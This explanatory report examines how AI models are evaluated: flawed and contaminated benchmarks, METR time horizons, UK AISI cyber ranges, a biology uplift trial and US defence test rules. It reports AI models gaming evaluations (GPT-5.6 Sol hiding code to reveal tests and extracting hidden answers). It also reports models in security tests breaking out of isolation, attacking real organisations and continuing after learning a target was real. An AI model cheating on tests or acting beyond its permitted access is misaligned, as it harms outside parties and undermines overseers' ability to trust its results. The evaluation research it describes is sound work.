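SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether models can fix software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, then writes its own fix. The fix counts as correct only if it passes all of the automated tests, which the model has not seen.

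OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen an older set for bad problems. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the slowdown came from the models or the problems, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them.

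The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem description. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for functionality beyond what is described. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical routine, but the tests cover three.

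The 59.4 percent comes to 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark. An engineer who failed those 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent. The best model, at 80.9 percent, was already close to that ceiling for honest work. The ceiling is approximate because OpenAI describes some of the flawed problems as extremely difficult rather than impossible. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept bad fixes, because OpenAI looked at problems that a model often failed.

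The second problem was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. Developers train models on public code, including these projects and their repairs. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes during training.

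To check more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only its identification number. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training. It found that exposed models were more likely to succeed but did not estimate how many points exposure added, so nobody can subtract the effect from an old score. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

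Keeping a benchmark's questions private helps prevent models from being trained on them, but it doesn't remove errors in the questions. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42 percent of the set. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

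Very hard benchmark questions are especially prone to errors, because few people can check the answers and each check takes a long time. Errors in FrontierMath had made models look worse than they were. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's collection of Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

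That is what we would expect if faulty questions lower every model's score by about the same amount. A mathematics benchmark can have quite a few wrong answers in its key and still show which of two models is better. Training exposure distorts comparisons more, because one company's model may have been trained on far more of the answers than another's.

### When a test becomes too easy

After the correction, Tier 4 had 43 problems. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had scored 98 percent, or 42 of the 43. A much better model could solve only one more problem, so Tier 4 was saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to be useful in comparing them.

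The result is also less precise than it looks. A model that could solve only 90 percent of such problems would have about a 6 percent chance of getting at least 42 out of 43. The score is strong evidence that Astra can find the answers to most problems of this kind. But models submit a final answer of a specified type, so the score does not show that a mathematician would accept the reasoning behind each answer.

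Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results show how differences become hard to measure when scores are near the maximum. Its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on reasoning effort in the Standard harness, but only from 96.7 to 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter. Extra reasoning may have been just as useful in the Provider Adapter, but the scores had almost no room to rise.

When models approach the maximum score on a test, test builders write harder ones. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark for fields such as chip design, law and finance on which the best model scores 12 percent. Such a test leaves room to measure improvement, but its users have to find out why models fail, because the problems themselves may be faulty. On SWE-bench Verified, more than half of the problems that o3 often failed turned out to be faulty.

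### How METR measures task length

It is hard to say what a model's rise from 60 to 70 percent on a benchmark means for anyone's work. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with individual steps. The time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

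METR first has people with relevant skills do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and scores the results automatically. Finally it fits a logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, with the logarithm of the human time as the measure of difficulty. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

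where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50 percent, and METR calls h the model's 50 percent time horizon.

A five-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long the model can work unattended, and the model may finish much sooner (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

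### From half the time to nearly every time

Few people would delegate a job to an assistant that fails half the time, and the horizon shrinks considerably as the required reliability rises. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes on METR's older set of tasks, but its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's designers, rounds the 50 percent figure to 4 hours and 50 minutes.

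Those two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal (h/t)^β. At 80 percent the odds are 4 to 1, so

(289/27)^β = 4, which gives β = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585

At 95 percent the odds are 19 to 1, so

t = 289 / 19^(1/0.585) ≈ 1.9 minutes

By this calculation, a model with a horizon of nearly five hours is 95 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person about two minutes, and would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take seven seconds.

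The seven-second figure is doubtful because two numbers from the middle of a curve are weak evidence about its ends. METR reported in 2025 that the models of the time already succeeded almost every time on short tasks, so the curve may well understate how reliable Opus 4.5 was on simple work. Newer models have also far overtaken Opus 4.5, so the two-minute figure illustrates the method and does not describe current AI.

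The choice of reliability level can change which model looks better. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's figures for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from a few months earlier, as 137 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. The figure for Opus 4.5 was twice as long at 50 percent and about equal at 80 percent. Extending both curves to 95 percent would put GPT-5 ahead, at 3.7 minutes, though that figure has the same weakness as the two minutes for Opus. A buyer who needs dependable results should at least look at the 80 percent figure before the 50 percent one.

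### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the answer depended on how it treated cheating. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests it would face. In another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR (2026) published three estimates:

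| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

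There are arguments for each rule, but none of them shows whether a model that cheated could have found the answer honestly. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, and counting it as success overstates it. Discarding the run removed all the data from several of the longest and most informative tasks. For the army's logistics assistant, the usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes most sense, because a plan that relies on forbidden shortcuts is a failure regardless of what the assistant could have done instead. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

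The estimates would have been less sensitive if METR had had more long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs much longer tasks that the model usually fails. If a model solves most of the day-long tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond them, and a handful of runs can change the estimate substantially.

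The shortage was already visible in February, when METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" in a comment quoted by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Lee writes that nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the jump was a statistical artefact.

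### METR's later updates

METR's (2026) September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which it called preliminary, used five hand-picked tasks over ten working days. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. A few such tasks can be much longer and more realistic than a hundred short ones, but they are not enough to fit a precise curve.

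METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a horizon of about one human working week for Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

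The doubling time is probably more trustworthy than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Those times come from few people, leave out failed attempts, and in some cases are estimates because no person finished the task. An error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes could be anywhere from about two to eleven hours. But every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

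If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the horizon still doubles in the same number of months. This does not hold if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test it without more data.

### Work without an answer key

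All of these measurements are easiest to make on tasks that software can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes METR's chart almost meaningless as a guide to real jobs. He also objects to its small, unrepresentative sample of people. His best evidence is METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. Unlike a hospital move, METR's tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with and seldom require a model to use a limited resource sparingly, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences.

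Automatic scoring can also pass work that fails at its purpose. Suppose an agent studying an open research question writes programs, runs experiments and produces a table of results. A test that checked only whether the programs ran would pass this work, but a researcher who knows the subject might reject it because the experiments do not answer the question or do not support the agent's conclusion.

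Testers have no answer key for such work, just as they have none for a hospital move. An expert has to spend time judging each result, and a second expert might accept what the first rejected.

METR's November update includes tasks of this type. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result at Epoch AI, where six models attempted some of the organisation's real work. None of the six, including the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark performance, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

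Companies have begun to publish success rates for the work they give to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That average covers large differences between kinds of work, such as 79 percent success at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If Astra's horizon is a full working week, these figures are surprisingly low for tasks of half a day or less.

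In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that, at 80 percent reliability, models manage tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, while extrapolations from benchmarks imply lengths 33 and 41 times greater. Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times generally skilled programmers who are new to the task, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. A five-hour task on METR's scale could therefore count as 30 minutes inside the company. Even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of three or four times, which fits Naam's argument that real work is messier than test tasks. His estimates rest on the companies' own figures, and he adjusted OpenAI's upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

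### The case for benchmarks

The same internal data can be used to defend benchmarks. Between March and October, while models' test scores were rising, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on half-day research tasks and nearly tripled it on tasks of four to eight hours, from 13 to 35 percent. The test scores overstated how much the models could do at work, but they correctly showed that the models were improving quickly. If the tests measured only memorised answers and clever harnesses, their scores would be unlikely to rise along with results on a company's private tasks.

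Scores on different benchmarks also tend to move together. Epoch AI combines many of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam notes that among the models METR had measured, a rise of about five points on that index went with a doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. Different people built these tests, with different tasks and different faults. When a new model does better on most of them, a real improvement is a much better explanation than a flaw in any one test.

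When its own measurement of Sol failed, METR still concluded from the long-term trend and the other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research. The test scores of every model Anthropic had built were also a main piece of evidence in METR's study of that company's internal data. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

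Agreement between tests is weaker evidence if they all share a bias. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures but warned that all three lean heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, where models are easy to train because software can check their answers. Scores on ten such benchmarks could rise while a model's judgement about stale road reports hardly improves. Rodriguez similarly cautions that METR's estimate applies to the kinds of tasks that people can easily measure.

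A buyer can still use the scores to draw up a shortlist. If one model beats another on most of a dozen recent benchmarks, run in comparable harnesses, it is probably the better one to try first on a job that resembles those tests. For the logistics assistant, the army could use the scores to pick two or three models, and an officer would then have to test whether any of them can plan a hospital move.

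## Can testing show what a system cannot do and what harm it may cause?

Testing can show what a system can do much more easily than what it cannot. One success proves that the system can do a task under the conditions of the test. A failure may mean that the system cannot do the task, or that the testers gave it too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools. Harm is harder to predict than ability, because it also depends on how the system tends to behave, who uses it and what safeguards are in place.

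The difference matters most when the ability is dangerous. An army that tests its logistics assistant badly may reject a useful product. But if a government wants to know whether a model could break into a hospital's network, a bad test is likely to suggest that it can't, whether or not it can.

### When the test causes the failure

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a system's best performance. It covers the harness, the instructions, the number of attempts and the budget for each, usually counted in tokens.

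Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) caps each attempt at a set of short security tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the cap. AISI says that the cap and its simple harness understate what models can do. That is acceptable for measuring a consistent trend, but the capped scores are not an upper limit on what models can do.

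Weak elicitation is a particular problem with open-weight models, because anyone can download one and spend as long as they like modifying it. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI did not tune its tests for these models and says it may have slightly underestimated them.

A system can also fail a test before it reaches the part that testers care about. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access Anthropic model, on a simulated network that included industrial equipment. The model did not finish, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. By May AISI had a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development, which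 completed the whole simulation in three of ten attempts.

Testers can make a failure more informative. They can raise the token budget until the results stop improving, try several harnesses, find where each attempt went wrong and start the system beyond that point. If the system still fails, they can report that a competent team with a stated budget could not get it to succeed. AISI could not make that claim in April because Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens, the largest budget AISI tried.

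The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report is a review of research, and its advisers included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

AISI's best-known security test is a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, the newer checkpoint finished in six of ten attempts.

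Three complete attacks show that the model tested in April can carry out the attack on this range, but not how often it would succeed. If the attempts are independent, three successes in ten give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent for the underlying success rate. Six in ten give about 26 to 88 percent.

The two intervals overlap so much that the 20 attempts on this range cannot show by themselves that the newer checkpoint was better, let alone that the model's ability doubled in a month. If both checkpoints were equally likely to succeed, chance would still split the nine successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37 percent of the time. AISI had other grounds for thinking the model had improved, including its success on the industrial range.

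Ten failures would also have been weak evidence of inability, because a model that succeeds one time in ten still fails all ten attempts about 35 percent of the time.

How much the success rate matters depends on the defenders. If an attacker can keep trying without anyone noticing, a 30 percent chance per attempt becomes a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten. Even a 7 percent chance becomes about 52 percent. An alert security team, however, might stop the attacker after the first failed attempt. The range had no active defenders, and a model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

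The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. It expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs put the success rate above about 74 percent, again with 95 percent confidence, so this result is much firmer than the spring results.

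But this result is firm only for the network that AISI ran. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers had intended. Their success therefore shows what they could do when starting partly inside the network, not whether they could have got that far without that extra access. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further differences from a real company. Nobody was responding to the attack, the network had no real users or cloud services, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.

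AISI also warns that better software around the models, a larger budget or a human assistant could improve on these results. The December test may therefore understate what the models can do and overstate the danger to a company with a good security team.

### Capability, propensity and harm

A system's capability is what it can do when someone makes a serious effort to get it to. Its propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. Realised harm is the damage that people or organisations actually suffer. The logistics assistant may be capable of sending a convoy order without an officer's signature. Its propensity is whether it tends to do so when, for example, a deadline is close. Realised harm occurs if it sends the order and the convoy runs out of fuel on a closed road.

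To establish a capability, testers look for the best performance they can get, so it makes sense to switch off safeguards and allow large budgets. To measure a propensity, they need to reproduce the relevant circumstances, repeat the run many times and count how often the behaviour occurs. For a released product, those circumstances include its normal safeguards and instructions.

A security test in July 2026 led to an unusually direct measurement of propensity. During the test, Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, tried to attack a real, unrelated software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the run repeatedly from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of these replays, compared with between 0 and 13 percent for three other models. This rules out a fluke and suggests that the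 cause lay partly in the model, since the others usually did something else from the same point. The 83 percent figure applies to a model that has already reached that point, in a security exercise, with its safeguards off, so it doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would attack outsiders across all its work.

Two models can also have similar capabilities but different propensities. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models, so comparing scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

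Assessing harm requires evidence from outside the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. A criminal would also need access to a suitable model and a way into the network. To find out how often all these conditions occur together, investigators need incident reports, records from victims and studies of people using the systems.

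Field evidence can also expose harm that tests miss. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. They call this mismatch between test results and real-world usefulness or risk the "evaluation gap".

Testers usually look for dangerous capabilities first because, if they could prove that a system was unable to do a task, they would not need to study its propensity to do it. Once they find a capability, a good record of behaviour is only partly reassuring, because a model that never attacks a network on its own initiative may still do so when a criminal asks.

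### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to learn whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to give it to some people and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

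The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the people with language models (5.2 percent) and five of those with only the internet (6.6 percent) succeeded.

The models could have seriously hindered the novices or helped them considerably, so this result does not prove that the models did not help. The success rate with a language model was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone, that interval covers success rates with a language model from about 1.6 to 17 percent.

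The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without the models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

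Other results suggest a modest benefit. The researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the group with language models than in the other group. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other.

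Even a modest benefit is less than many people expected from written tests, since language models were already outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks. One explanation is that novices, unlike experts, don't know what to ask and can't spot a bad answer. Another is that these novices got less out of the models than they could have. Two in five never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But participants who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have solved the problem.

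The trial was well designed, but developers have since replaced the models it tested. It began in June 2025 with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. The results appeared in February 2026. By the time of the Zero Energy announcement, the newest model in the trial was more than a year old. Careful trials with people take time to plan, run and analyse, and developers released new models throughout. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools and more experienced users could do better.

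Some of the findings will last longer. The success rate of novices who used only the internet does not depend on which language model is current, so later researchers can use it to plan larger trials. The trial also gives good reason to doubt any claim about novices that rests only on a model's answers to written questions.

The trial does not show that developers were wrong to be cautious. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. The trial could not rule this out either, and a rise from 6.6 to 17 percent would be alarming for a task of that kind.

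### A thousand clean trials

Some failures are so harmful that even a very low rate would be unacceptable, and ordinary tests are too small to measure such rates. Suppose the logistics assistant handles 1,000 representative requests without causing serious harm. Using the same zero-failure calculation as for narrow systems, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the rate of such failures is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a million uses would produce 3,000 failures. The true number could be far lower or even zero, but testers could not promise fewer based on this test. To lower the limit to one failure in a million uses, they would need about three million trials without a serious failure. If each trial took an hour, that would be more than 1,400 years of full-time work.

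A million uses is a small number for a popular system. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each made only one request a week, together they would make a million requests in less than 15 minutes.

An Anthropic review shows how easily testers could miss a rare event. In July 2026 the company examined 141,006 security test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in six of them, or about one in 23,500. If such events occurred independently at that rate, someone who checked 1,000 runs would have a 96 percent chance of finding none.

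The failures were not independent, because four of the six runs came from the same test scenario. An average over all 141,006 runs is therefore a poor measure of the risk in a scenario with that fault. Anyone who reused the scenario could have seen the same failure repeatedly.

Testers can learn more about rare failures by concentrating on the situations that lead to them. The chance of an attack is the chance of reaching a dangerous situation multiplied by the chance that the model then attacks. Anthropic replayed one such situation and estimated the second chance at 83 percent. If one run in 10,000 reached a similar point, there would be 83 attacks per million runs, and if one in 100,000 did, there would be about eight. The replays cannot show which rate is closer to the truth, because that depends on how people use the model.

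Organisations also use red teams, groups of testers who look for ways a system could fail or be misused. They often find problems that random sampling would miss. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little time or limited access. Malicious users, who are far more numerous and have no deadline, may find weaknesses that the team missed. The number of failures a red team finds also depends on its members and their instructions, so it is not an estimate of how often users will encounter failures.

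### When tests reached real organisations

The six runs Anthropic found affected three organisations. In the most serious case, the models obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had started looking after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

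Government testers had similar trouble. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI found no resulting harm. The attempted attack that Anthropic later replayed came from this exercise. In October, India's cybersecurity agency said that models under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records, according to Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026). That month, agents in an outside evaluation also probed a research group's website and impersonated its staff, but obtained no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

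The affected organisations rarely detected the intrusion. None of the Indian ones did, and neither did the two that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account. Counts of reported incidents are therefore probably too low, and a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a system has done no harm.

Anthropic attributes its incidents mainly to a faulty test environment. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its contractor, Irregular, had left a connection open. This explains how the models reached real systems, but not fully why one of them carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three stopped. Anthropic is right that three incidents are too few to establish that newer models behave better. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 often continued in AISI's later investigation even after the investigators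 told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, which suggests a problem with the model as well as the test environment.

The clearest lesson for test facilities is to check that an environment is isolated before each test instead of relying on an agreement that it should be. Anthropic now says that such environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. When testers switch off safeguards to measure capability, they also remove a protection that might have contained a mistake. The instructions given to a model should state which systems are part of the test, but a facility cannot depend on the model obeying them.

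Live monitoring would limit the damage when isolation fails. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it did not discover them until late July. AISI ended its affected runs within about an hour of a security alert and is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls.

Outside evaluators can be more independent than a developer's own staff, but if several developers rely on the same one, a single setup error can affect them all. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents in tests overseen by the contractor Irregular, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. A developer therefore has to inspect its evaluator's facilities as carefully as its own.

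Stricter isolation makes a test less realistic, because a closed simulation omits much of what a model would meet in use. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that the best way to test some models' hacking ability may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. He has a commercial interest in running such tests, but Bloomberg reports that AISI has made the same argument. Even so, AISI kept internet access off for Zero Energy, and it plans to strengthen the range's isolation before the next version.

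## What do governments test before they use these systems?

Governments have detailed test procedures for narrow AI but few that fit a general-purpose model, and the checks they announce are often about data security. The best-documented case is the US Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War. The department gives millions of people access to commercial chatbots, but its manual for operational testing of AI excludes the kind of AI that chatbots use.

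### Binding rules that exclude generative AI

The US Department of Defense's instructions and manuals on testing set out what a programme has to do, while its guidebooks explain how to do it, according to briefing slides from CSIAC (2025), one of the department's information centres. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general policy on operational testing. DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, took effect on the same day in December 2024.

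The manual sets demanding requirements for testing narrow systems. Developers and testers share one set of test data so that both measure the model in the same way. Testers also need an independent set that the developers never see, with realistic scenarios, unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. For the vehicle detector, this set might include pictures taken in snow or through a dirty lens. Testers then have to evaluate the detector inside the complete system, with the people who use it, and keep testing after deployment.

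None of these procedures applies to the logistics assistant. The Department of Defense says the manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, and promises to update it when test procedures for them mature. The general instruction still covers systems the department buys through its acquisition process, so an official testing the assistant would have general procedures to follow, but none written for that kind of system.

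A separate directive, DoDD 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to be reviewed before development begins and again before fielding, with evidence that they work under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. It would apply to a drone that selects its own targets but not to an assistant that drafts road moves. This directive is also changing. President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that the memorandum orders the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal reports a 90-day deadline and predicts that the new version will keep a person involved in lethal decisions, while perhaps relaxing the rules for less risky systems.

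### The 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI is for government test teams, and much of its advice concerns a weakness in how trials are usually chosen. Testers normally try a limited number of conditions and estimate what happens between them, which works if behaviour changes smoothly. An aircraft's behaviour can change abruptly near the speed of sound, but testers know from physics where to expect this. For most machine learning models, testers have no theory for predicting where a small change in the input will cause a large change in the output. The department therefore warns that this method makes such models look more predictable than they are.

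Its remedy is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Testers can use conventional designs for the average. To find the worst cases, they search for failures, using the result of each trial to choose the next.

The guidebook also asks testers to check what the developers are trying to maximise. It gives the example of a system that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only detecting attacks, training will favour a detector that raises the alarm too readily. If the detector sampled the air every minute and gave a false alarm on 1 percent of clean samples, soldiers would put on their masks about 14 times a day for no reason. They would probably soon stop responding, even if the detector was good at catching real attacks.

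When a model performs well on average but sometimes fails badly, engineers can add what the guidebook calls runtime assurance. They run the model alongside a less capable but more dependable alternative, and a decision module switches between them in real time. The module might reject the model's output if the current input is unlike anything in the training or test data. Testers then also have to check whether the module detects when the model is unreliable, whether it switches in time, and whether the alternative can do the job. If the alternative is a person, they have to check that the person is alert enough to take over.

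Other advice concerns users. Testers should test the training on ordinary service members instead of engineers or hand-picked crews, measure performance when workload suddenly increases, and check whether people's trust in the system matches its reliability. They should also keep measuring performance after deployment and decide in advance how far it can fall before someone intervenes.

The guidebook mentions the problem of testing a system without a fixed task but does not solve it. In a short passage on generative AI, the department says that testers may need to find out how well a model does a specified task and which other tasks it can do reliably. It calls the testing of such models "still in its infancy". Most of the detailed advice, such as checking that the training data cover the whole mission, depends on the system having a defined mission.

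Buying a finished commercial model makes this harder. The army may never see the training data, and the guidebook warns that standard contract wording on data and software may not give the government that data or the model. Without the training data, a decision module cannot easily detect requests that are unlike it. The advice on worst cases, ordinary users and monitoring is more useful, because testers can follow it without knowing how the model was built.

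The Department of Defense (2025) also produced a companion guidebook on autonomous systems, which testers would need too if the army let the assistant act on its own plans.

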